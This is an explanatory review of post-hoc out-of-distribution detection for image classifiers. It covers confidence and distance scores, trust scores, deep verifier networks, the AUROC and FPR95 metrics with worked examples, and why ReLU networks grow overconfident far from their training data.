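# Post-hoc out-of-distribution detection: how well it works, alone and combined with distance measures

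## What a post-hoc detector does and how its performance is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike the data on which a machine-learning model was trained. It is needed because a classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it learned. For example, a network trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs outputs one number for each class, and the program reports the class with the larger number. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, it therefore reports a cat or a dog, sometimes with a high probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and notes that a confident error is possible whenever the aeroplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs. A detector works alongside the classifier and tries to flag such inputs so that a person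 can look at them before anyone acts on the label.

Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution is, roughly, the source that generates the examples, with its particular mix of classes and styles. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish covariate shift, a change of style or setting, from semantic shift, the arrival of new classes. If a classifier is trained on photos of cats and dogs, a cartoon of a cat still has a correct label, and developers usually want the classifier to find it. Most research on OOD detection concerns inputs that have no correct label, such as an aeroplane.

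Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs plainly do not. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives the example of a wolf, which is near-OOD for a classifier trained to recognise dogs. In practice, researchers test with whole datasets. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) counts the similar ten-class set CIFAR-10 as near-OOD and pictures of textures, handwritten digits and house numbers as far-OOD. Under its rule, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD data also differ obviously in style. An ordinary photograph of an aeroplane would therefore be near-OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier. Most people would not call that "near", so near-OOD results from different papers are not always comparable. The distinction matters because near-OOD inputs tend to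 be harder for existing detectors, according to *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025), and because most test sets in the earlier literature were far-OOD by the standard of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the benchmark's second edition.

### Adding a detector to a finished classifier

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before it. The activations just before the output layer, called features, form a list of, for example, 512 or 2,048 numbers, depending on the network. Researchers treat this list as a point in feature space, which has one dimension per feature. The output layer combines the features into one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

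A post-hoc detector is a rule that computes a single score from some of these numbers in an already trained network, without retraining it. The developer chooses the score and a threshold, commonly the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Any input that scores below the threshold counts as OOD. Setting the threshold requires only ID data, which is convenient because nobody can collect examples of everything the classifier might receive.

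The alternative is to change the training. In outlier exposure, for instance, developers show the network a large collection of unrelated images during training and teach it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. Other methods alter the loss function or generate artificial outliers from the ID data. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call all of these methods "training-driven". They reserve "post-hoc" for rules that score every input on its own, and put methods that learn from the stream of test inputs in a separate group.

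As Yang and colleagues point out, practitioners like post-hoc detectors mainly because retraining a large model can cost more than a production team can afford. Practitioners also like that the detector leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore stays the same, and a team can add, swap or remove the detector without validating the classifier again.

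Under this definition, a post-hoc detector can use more than the classifier's outputs. A confidence score uses those outputs, for example the largest softmax probability. A distance score measures how far an input lies from the training data, usually in feature space. Most distance scores work on a frozen network, as confidence scores do, but some distance methods retrain the network to pull each class into a tighter cluster and are therefore not post-hoc. Lu and colleagues list two of the best-known distance scores, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, among post-hoc methods. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, put Mahalanobis distance in the same post-hoc group as the softmax and energy scores. Because the categories overlap, a claim that "post-hoc methods" lose to "distance-based methods" usually means that confidence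 scores lose to distance scores. Distance scores also need the training data, or at least stored statistics about them, while the basic confidence scores need only the logits.

### Three confidence scores and some refinements

Write the logits for an input as $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each of $K$ classes. The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

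$$\text{MSP} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum logit skips the softmax and takes the largest raw number:

$$\text{MaxLogit} = \max_k z_k$$

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm:

$$E = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. ID inputs tend to have low energy, so detectors use the negative energy, $-E$, as the score to keep the convention that a high score means "familiar".

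Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and rabbits gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 58.32. The maximum softmax probability is 54.60 / 58.32 = 0.94, the maximum logit is 4, and the negative energy is the natural logarithm of 58.32, or 4.07. Two more sets of logits show where the scores diverge.

| Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
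|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
| 1, −2, −3 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.33 | 4 | 5.10 |

Lowering every logit by 3 does not change the softmax probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, notes that the energy score keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax normalises away. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a maximum softmax probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. They also derived that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy (in the first row, 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.94). Both the maximum logit and the negative energy tend to be higher for ID inputs, so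 subtracting one from the other loses part of the signal.

The last row of the table shows a different weakness. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, pointed out that a classifier with hundreds of classes often has several that look alike. The classifier may split its probability among them when it sees an ordinary in-distribution image, which gives the image a low softmax score. The maximum logit does not fall when this happens.

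Later methods adjust the network's inputs or activations before computing such a score. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a large temperature and changes the pixels slightly to raise the top probability, which tends to rise more for ID images. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that OOD images often produce unusually large activations, so they clip activations at a fixed ceiling. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced ASH, which deletes most of an input's activations, often around 90%, and in its stronger versions rescales the rest or sets them all to one value.

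Clipping can slightly reduce the classifier's accuracy if the classifier also makes its predictions from the clipped activations. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, dropped from 75.1% to 73.8%. Using the clipped activations only for detection and the original ones for the label avoids this drop, but requires computing the output layer twice. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reported less favourable results for both methods than the original papers did. It added ReAct and ASH to nine output-based scores on two convolutional networks and measured how well they flagged inputs the classifier gets wrong (failure detection). ASH made almost no difference on average, and ReAct made all nine scores worse.

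### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers most often report two metrics, the AUROC and the FPR95. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

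For example, a detector might give twenty ID inputs the scores 31, 42, 50, 55, 60, 63, 66, 69, 71, 73, 75, 77, 79, 81, 83, 85, 88, 91, 94 and 99, and five OOD inputs the scores 20, 35, 45, 52 and 61. To accept 95% of the ID inputs, the detector must accept nineteen of the twenty, which puts the threshold at 42.

| OOD score | ID inputs that score higher | Accepted at a threshold of 42? |
|---|---|---|
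| 20 | 20 | no |
| 35 | 19 | no |
| 45 | 18 | yes |
| 52 | 17 | yes |
| 61 | 15 | yes |

The 20 ID and five OOD inputs form 100 ID-OOD pairs, and the ID input scores higher in 89 of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. Three of the five OOD inputs pass the threshold, so the FPR95 is 60%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use, while the FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores.

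"Positive" in these papers usually means ID, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID, not a false alarm. Some papers report the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is 1 minus the FPR95, or 40% in the example.

FPR95 and AUROC can change by very different amounts, and one can improve while the other gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51% to 33%, but the AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. On the house-number images, the FPR95 improved from 48% to 36% while the AUROC got slightly worse. The effect of changing the score also depends on the classifier. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found almost no difference between the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit on CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.901 against 0.902), but on a network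 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.858.

Liu and colleagues' paper also gives some idea of how much performance a developer gives up by using a post-hoc detector instead of retraining the network. When they fine-tuned the same kind of CIFAR-10 network to give high energy to a large set of outlier photographs, the average FPR95 dropped to 3.3%, a tenth of the post-hoc figure. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, since the fine-tuned network had seen a very broad sample of unfamiliar images.

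### Three meanings of "performs poorly"

A critic who says a detector performs poorly may mean that it is near chance, worse than a simple baseline, or too weak to rely on in use. Each claim needs different evidence. One set of results from Sun and colleagues includes an example of each. They tested several scores on a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on ImageNet, with OOD photographs from four other collections.

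| Score | Kind | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | confidence | 0.82 | 67% |
| Energy | confidence | 0.86 | 58% |
| Energy with ReAct clipping | confidence | 0.93 | 31% |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance | 0.55 | 87% |

Mahalanobis distance performed near chance in this test. On two of the four collections its AUROC was only 0.42, which means that it rated an OOD image as more familiar than an in-distribution one more often than not. Li and colleagues also obtained an AUROC near chance, 0.537, with a network that had learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then had to reject dogs. Results like these show that a score carries almost no usable information about the inputs in question. The same score can do better in other settings, and Sun and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance on a smaller network, MobileNet.

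Even that 0.71 was worse than the 0.79 that a simple baseline, the maximum softmax probability, reached on MobileNet. A detector can perform far above chance and still not justify its added complexity when compared with a simpler score. This happens fairly often, since simple scores such as the maximum softmax probability remain highly competitive on newer benchmarks, according to Li and colleagues. The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline, which is usually the maximum softmax probability.

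Whether a detector is too weak to rely on depends on its use, so it can't be judged from a benchmark figure alone. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.9 is "Good". The maximum softmax probability falls in that range on the ResNet-50, yet it accepts two out of three OOD images. They also warned that the AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other, as is normal in deployment. Suppose a system receives 10,000 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs, and uses the best score in the table, energy with ReAct clipping. At the 95% threshold, it stops 69 of the OOD inputs and accepts 31. It also stops 500 ID inputs, so about seven in eight of its alarms are false.

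## The early case against classifier confidence: trust scores and verifier networks

Two papers proposed replacements for the confidence scores that most detectors then used. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced a trust score, which compares the distances from an input to the training examples of each class. In *Deep Verifier Networks*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to check the label that the first one gives. Neither group claimed that post-hoc detectors in general perform poorly, and the trust score is itself a post-hoc detector.

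Jiang and colleagues gave two reasons to look beyond the classifier's own confidence. First, softmax probabilities are often miscalibrated, so a classifier that reports 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time. Second, the usual corrections rescale the probabilities but keep the inputs in the same order, at least when there are two classes. If the classifier was more confident about a wrong prediction than a right one, it still is after the correction, and a detector with a threshold depends on that order. Jiang and colleagues therefore turned to the labelled training data.

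### How the trust score works

The method has two steps. The first cleans the training data and doesn't involve the classifier. For each training example, the algorithm finds the smallest distance within which there are $k$ examples of the same class, counting the example itself. A large distance means the example is in a sparse region and may be an outlier. In each class, the algorithm discards the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the largest distances, and the rest form the high-density set of that class.

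The second step takes a new input $x$ and the class $h(x)$ that the classifier predicted. It computes

$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{d\big(x, H_{\tilde h(x)}\big)}{d\big(x, H_{h(x)}\big)}$$

where $H_c$ is the high-density set of class $c$, $d$ is the distance to the closest example in a set, and $\tilde h(x)$ is the nearest class other than the predicted one. If the trust score is above 1, the predicted class is also the nearest class. If it is below 1, another class is nearer, and a nearest-neighbour classifier working on the cleaned data would have given a different label.

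Suppose a network reduces every photograph to a single number. Five training photographs of cats lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and five of dogs lie at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 18. With $k = 3$ and $\alpha = 20\%$, the first step measures a distance of 1 or 2 for the first four cats and 6 for the cat at 9, so it discards that cat. It discards the dog at 18 for the same reason.

| Position of new photograph | Predicted class | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Trust score |
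|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | cat | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | cat | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | cat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | dog | 96 | 87 | 1.10 |

The photograph at 8 shows why the cleaning step is useful. The classifier labelled it a cat, but the nearest dog is half as far away as the nearest remaining cat, which gives a low score of 0.5. If the outlying cat at 9 had stayed in the data, the distance to the nearest cat would have been 1 and the score 2, and the prediction would have looked reliable.

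The photograph at 100 is nothing like the training data, yet its score is almost the same as that of the ambiguous photograph at 7, because a ratio discards the absolute distance. As an input moves away from all the classes, the two distances grow together and their ratio approaches 1. A threshold of 1.2 would catch the photograph at 100 but also reject every ID photograph that lies about halfway between the classes. The trust score is therefore better suited to catching a wrong choice between known classes than to catching an input that belongs to none of them.

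The trust score needs only the predicted label and a set of labelled examples, so it works with any trained classifier, even one whose internals are hidden. It is therefore a post-hoc detector as well as a distance score. The maximum softmax probability, which it beats in some cases, is also a post-hoc score. Developers can measure the distances on raw inputs, the activations of a network layer, or any other representation of the data.

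### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues also proved (Theorem 4) that, given enough training data, a sufficiently low trust score means with high probability that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a sufficiently high score means that the two agree. The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable label for an input under the true distribution, so no other classifier makes fewer errors on average.

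How low or high the score must be depends on a margin $\gamma$. The theorem assumes that when an input's distance to one class is less than $1 - \gamma$ times its distance to another, the closer class is the more probable label. If $\gamma = 0.2$ and we ignore the error from limited data, a trust score below 0.8 implies disagreement and a score above 1.25 implies agreement. The theorem doesn't cover scores between those values, so in the table it would apply to 0.5 and 5 but not to 1 and 1.10.

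The proof, in the appendix of the longer version of *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), is short. A finite sample gives only an estimate of where each class is dense, and the error in that estimate limits how far the computed ratio can be from the true one. If the computed ratio is low enough, the true ratio must be below $1 - \gamma$, and by assumption another class is then more probable than the predicted one. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nearness indicates the right label. The harder part is showing that the estimation error shrinks as the training set grows.

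The error may shrink very slowly as data is added, because for $n$ examples in $D$ dimensions, the bound on it falls no faster than $n^{-1/(2D)}$. Halving the bound takes at least $2^{2D}$ times as much data, which is about a thousand times in five dimensions and a trillion times in 20. Jiang and colleagues had a partial answer. If the data lie on or near a surface with fewer dimensions, the rate depends on the dimension of that surface rather than $D$. They considered this a reason to expect the method to work even on high-dimensional data, since real data often have few true degrees of freedom.

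A classifier can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of the animals with a certain appearance are cats and 40% are dogs, the Bayes-optimal label is "cat", which is wrong 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that the theorem does not guarantee that the score can predict misclassification, only that it can predict when a classifier "is making an unreasonable decision". The guarantee is also of little use for the kind of OOD inputs studied in most detection research. A photograph of an aeroplane has no correct label under a distribution of cats and dogs, so there is no Bayes-optimal answer for the classifier to agree with.

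### How the trust score did in experiments

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five small public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI). For each dataset they trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. They randomly split the data in half, used one half to compute trust scores and the other to evaluate them, and averaged the results over repeated runs (20 for the datasets shown in the main paper). They ranked the test examples by trust score and measured how many of those above each percentile the classifier had labelled correctly. They then reversed the ranking and measured how many of the lowest-scoring examples it had labelled wrongly. The trust score did better than the classifier's confidence throughout. It also beat a simpler ratio that ignores the classifier's prediction, the distance to the nearest class divided by the distance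 to the second nearest. Jiang and colleagues presented the results as curves, so there is no single figure for the size of the gain.

The test was repeated on a small dataset of handwritten digits, using a neural network at several stages of training. The trust score stayed ahead, but its lead shrank as the network became more accurate.

The image experiments were less favourable. They used four trained convolutional networks, each with its own dataset.

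| Dataset | Content | Classes | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 99.07% |
| SVHN | photographs of house numbers | 10 | 95.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 10 | 93.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 100 | 70.48% |

For each network they measured distances on the logits, on the layer before the logits, and on a version of that layer compressed to 20 dimensions. They concluded that on high-dimensional data the trust score may offer "little or no improvement" over the classifier's confidence, and they called the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". The CIFAR-100 network got three in ten images wrong, which left plenty of errors for a better score to detect, so the shrinking lead on the digits doesn't explain this failure. The number of dimensions in the layer doesn't fully explain it either, since the method still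 failed when the layer was compressed to 20.

Jiang and colleagues skipped the cleaning step on these datasets to save time. The image results therefore come from a plain ratio of nearest-neighbour distances, not the full algorithm that the theorem covers. They did try choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation, but it brought no improvement.

Early in the paper, they say that the score's usefulness depends on the space used to measure distances, and that deeper layers generally work better. In the image experiments, however, they saw little difference between layers. The two statements are compatible if the important difference is between raw inputs and late layers, because all three representations in those experiments came from the end of the network.

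In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published for *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, one referee raised a related concern, that the score seemed to depend heavily on the geometry of the space. The same referee objected to the word "trust". A user who sees a trust score of 1.3 cannot tell how likely the prediction is to be right, and converting scores to percentiles doesn't help, since a prediction at the 90th percentile need not be right 90% of the time. This objection matters less for a detector, which needs only a good ranking and a threshold. Another referee found the evaluation persuasive, and a third praised the simplicity of the algorithms.

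All of these experiments measured failure detection on ID data. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the trust score could also reveal a shift in the incoming data, but they did not test it on OOD inputs. Other researchers did, with mixed results. In one experiment in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019), the trust score and the maximum softmax probability both had a false positive rate of 100% on images of random noise, while the method introduced in the paper had a rate of 0%. The three methods performed about equally well on ordinary classification errors.

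Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, were more positive. They trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on small pictures of clothing. The clothing received significantly lower trust scores, while the network often classified a shirt as the digit eight with about 99% confidence. They reported no AUROC or FPR95, so it is unclear how large the advantage is in practice. Digits against clothing is also an easy, far-OOD test. As expected from the ratio, images that a separate outlier test marked as OOD had a mean trust score close to 1 (0.97), compared with 1.32 for the others.

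The softmax baseline also proved hard to beat in later work on failure detection. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested more advanced scores on medical images, and none consistently outperformed it across datasets. But *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) introduced a score for models that match images with text, which beat the baseline in one comparison. It raised the AUROC for spotting misclassified images from 0.822 to 0.848 and reduced the share of errors that went undetected at the 95% threshold from 70% to 63%.

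### How a deep verifier network works

A classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$. Che and colleagues used a verifier that estimates the reverse, $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the image given the label. If the classifier labels a photograph of an aeroplane "cat", the verifier estimates how likely such a photograph would be among pictures of cats. If this estimate is below a threshold, the system rejects the input.

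A simpler design would estimate $p(x)$, the probability of the image regardless of its label. Che and colleagues gave two reasons for including the label. Pictures of one class vary less than pictures of all classes, so they are easier to model. Including the label also helps against adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier. A picture of a dog with a few changed pixels still looks like a normal picture, so $p(x)$ stays high. If the classifier calls it a cat, $p(x \mid \text{cat})$ is low, because the image still looks like a dog.

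The verifier is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the image from $z$ and a label. The decoder receives the true label during training and the classifier's predicted label afterwards.

This design has a weakness. The encoder can store everything about the image in $z$, including its class, and the decoder can then ignore the label. In that case the verifier would rebuild the aeroplane just as well under the label "cat" as under any other, and it would no longer be checking the classifier's answer. Che and colleagues prevent this with a disentanglement penalty, the last term in the quantity that training minimises:

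$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z, y)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \lambda\,\hat I(y, z)$$

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the image badly. The second keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a standard normal. The third, $\hat I(y,z)$, estimates the mutual information between the label and $z$, which is zero when $z$ reveals nothing about the class. The estimate comes from a small additional network trained to distinguish real pairs of $z$ and $y$ from mismatched ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages $z$ from carrying class information so that the decoder can learn the class only from the label.

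Che and colleagues gave an intuitive argument, not a proof, that an OOD image should score badly whatever the encoder does with it. If the encoder produces an unusual $z$, the image scores badly because the verifier also estimates how common each value of $z$ was in training. If $z$ is ordinary, the decoder builds an ordinary picture of the predicted class, which won't match the input. The argument assumes that the decoder never rebuilds an unfamiliar image.

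To compute the score, the verifier draws 100 values of $z$ for the image and combines them into an estimate of $\log p(x \mid y)$. The threshold $\delta$ is set, as usual, to accept 95% of ID validation images.

Che and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD images. The true negative rate is 1 minus the FPR95.

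| Version of the verifier | True negative rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.4% | 0.992 |
| Assumes the standard distribution for $z$ instead of estimating it | 95.3% | 0.967 |
| Encoder also receives the label | 93.7% | 0.955 |
| No disentanglement penalty | 62.6% | 0.847 |

Without the penalty, the verifier does much worse than ODIN, the adjusted softmax score from the previous section, which rejected 86.6% of the same images. The other two reduced versions also fall below the 96.4% Mahalanobis distance reached. The verifier's lead on this pair of datasets therefore depends on getting several details right, and training a second network to model the images is not enough by itself to beat a distance score.

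A verifier leaves the classifier unchanged, like other post-hoc detectors, and the same verifier can work with a new classifier for the same classes. But it is not quite post-hoc in the usual sense, because it requires training a generative model, while confidence and distance scores need no second network.

Researchers still use the idea of checking an input against its predicted label. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a study of adversarial examples, trains a second classifier and flags an image when that classifier gives a low probability to the first classifier's label. This avoids modelling images. On CIFAR-10, the second classifier was less accurate than the first (86% against 93%), and the system wrongly flagged about 5.6% of unaltered images.

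### The verifier against ODIN and Mahalanobis distance

Che and colleagues' main comparison includes two earlier detectors, ODIN and one labelled "SUF". According to their reference list, SUF is the method from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). This is the Mahalanobis distance score, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the features. Lee and colleagues report the same values for Mahalanobis distance as Che and colleagues do for SUF, which confirms the match.

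Lee and colleagues chose the settings for both earlier detectors in two ways. First, they used 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset they later tested on. Second, because a developer may have no OOD examples, they used ID images and adversarial versions of them. Che and colleagues used the same two methods.

The next table gives true negative rates in percent. The first two columns are for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the OOD data. The next two give averages over all 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set that the two papers share. The softmax row comes from Lee and colleagues.

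| Detector | Kind | CIFAR-100 and SVHN, tuned on OOD images | CIFAR-100 and SVHN, tuned on adversarial images | Average, tuned on OOD images | Average, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | confidence | 20.3 | 20.3 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| ODIN | confidence | 62.7 | 12.2 | 72.0 | 60.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance | 91.9 | 41.9 | 94.7 | 86.2 |
| Deep verifier network | verifier | 98.5 | 86.2 | 98.1 | 96.5 |

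When tuned with OOD images, the distance score came close to the verifier. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, its AUROC was 0.984 and the verifier's was 0.988. The distance score is a post-hoc detector, and it rejected 92% of the OOD images, while the plain softmax score missed four out of five. The table is therefore weak evidence that post-hoc detectors fail in general.

However, the distance score depended heavily on tuning with OOD images. Without them, it rejected 41.9% of the house numbers instead of 91.9%, and ODIN fell to 12.2%, below the plain softmax score it was meant to improve. Of the 18 pairs, Mahalanobis distance fell most on this one, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Its average across all 18 fell by only about nine points. Later benchmarks examined the effect of tuning more systematically.

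Che and colleagues say that they tune only the verifier's threshold, and only on ID images. If so, its results should be identical in the two set-ups, as they are for the softmax score, which has nothing to tune. Instead, the verifier's true negative rate drops from 98.5% to 86.2%. A different threshold can't explain the drop, because the metric fixes the threshold at 95% acceptance and the AUROC, which uses no threshold, also falls, from 0.988 to 0.863. Something else about the verifier must have differed between the set-ups, and the main text does not explain what. This makes the claim that the verifier needs no OOD examples less secure.

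The table also contains errors. For a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of scenes as the OOD data, it lists an accuracy of 99.9% at separating the two sets and an AUROC of 0.982. With 10,000 images in each set, that accuracy implies an AUROC of at least 0.998. Another row gives ODIN's result as 96.6, but Lee and colleagues reported 69.6, the figure used in the averages above. Che and colleagues also write that Glow, another type of generative model, tends to assign higher probability to OOD images than to ID images, which makes it puzzling that their Glow-based verifier rejected 96.5% of the house numbers in the CIFAR-100 test. These problems don't change the overall ranking, but small differences between the verifier and Mahalanobis distance deserve little weight.

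The comparison is also narrow. House numbers are far-OOD for a classifier of everyday objects, and the table has no test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the standard near-OOD pair. When Che and colleagues applied the verifier to image captioning, its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.74. With a caption generator trained on bird pictures, the verifier rejected only 35% of general photographs at the 95% threshold. They reported no results for competing detectors on that task.

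### What the two papers actually claimed

Jiang and colleagues wrote that "a classifier may simply not be the best judge of its own trustworthiness" and showed that a distance score ranks predictions better on data of low and medium dimension. They did not evaluate ODIN or any other OOD detector. Three years later, Delaney and colleagues drew a similarly limited conclusion. They called softmax probabilities a poor guide to a shift in the data and recommended the trust score, another post-hoc method, instead.

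Che and colleagues objected that many earlier methods need OOD examples to choose their settings, and that others require retraining the classifier or changing its structure. The table above supports the first objection. The second does not apply to ODIN or Mahalanobis distance, although Che and colleagues wrote that both involve a "model change" that increases the classifier's error rate. Liang and colleagues describe ODIN as requiring no change to a trained network, and Lee and colleagues say their Mahalanobis method works on any trained softmax classifier without retraining. The increase that Che and colleagues list is small, from 4.51% to 4.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.27% to 22.37% on CIFAR-100. A developer should be able to avoid it by altering the image only for the detector and taking the label from the original image.

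Neither paper says that post-hoc detectors perform poorly, and searches of the later literature found no paper that attributes that claim to either of them. *Trust, but Verify* (2023) lists the trust score among methods that detect misclassified inputs without retraining the classifier. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) builds on a similar idea by combining an input's neighbours with the classifier's output.

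The evidence at the time did not support the general claim either. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that the softmax probability is misleading when read directly as a confidence level, but still separates ID from OOD inputs well enough for "successful detection". A July 2026 review by Gillis and Trappenberg still presents ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and energy as post-hoc improvements on that baseline.

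Other authors later made broader criticisms. *Position*, a version of the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, argues that a classifier trained only on ID classes cannot be expected to identify OOD inputs. That argument covers distance scores in feature space as well as confidence scores, so it would also count against the trust score. The result closest to the general claim is from *MOOD* (Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026), which tested 15 post-hoc detectors on networks that predict material properties. All 15, including distance scores, had an AUROC of around 0.5.

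## Theoretical reasons why a trained classifier can miss unfamiliar inputs

Theory gives several reasons why a detector may fail, each covering a different range of detectors. A 2018 theorem about a common type of network concerns the softmax probability. The argument in *Position* also covers distance scores. Results on learnability, published since 2022, apply to any method trained only on ID data, including verifiers.

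### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these classifiers can assign nearly 100% confidence to predictions on inputs that are nothing like their training data.

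Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by weight alone. Every cat in the training data weighs 4 kg and every dog weighs 6 kg. For an animal that weighs $x$ kg, the trained network computes the logits

$$z_{\text{cat}} = \max(0,\ 6 - x), \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = \max(0,\ x - 4)$$

| Weight | Cat logit | Dog logit | Maximum softmax probability | Negative energy | Distance to nearest training example |
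|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 0 |
| 5 kg | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.69 | 1 |
| 6 kg | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 0 |
| 8 kg | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 4.02 | 2 |
| 20 kg | 0 | 16 | 0.9999999 | 16.00 | 14 |

If someone puts a 20 kg goat on the scales, the network classifies it as a dog with nearly 100% confidence, compared with only 88% for the dogs it was trained on. The energy score also fails to flag the goat as unusual, but the distance score correctly flags it.

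The general proof follows the same pattern. A ReLU has a single bend and the network's other operations add no curves, so each logit is made of finitely many linear pieces. An input that keeps growing in one direction eventually enters a piece that extends to infinity and stays in it. In the example, this happens at 6 kg. On that piece, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit unless two of them change at exactly the same rate. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the top probability approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

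The theorem covers the softmax probability, and its conclusion doesn't always hold for other confidence scores. If all the logits fall at different rates as the input moves away, the softmax probability still approaches 1, but the maximum logit and the negative energy drop, so those two scores would flag the input.

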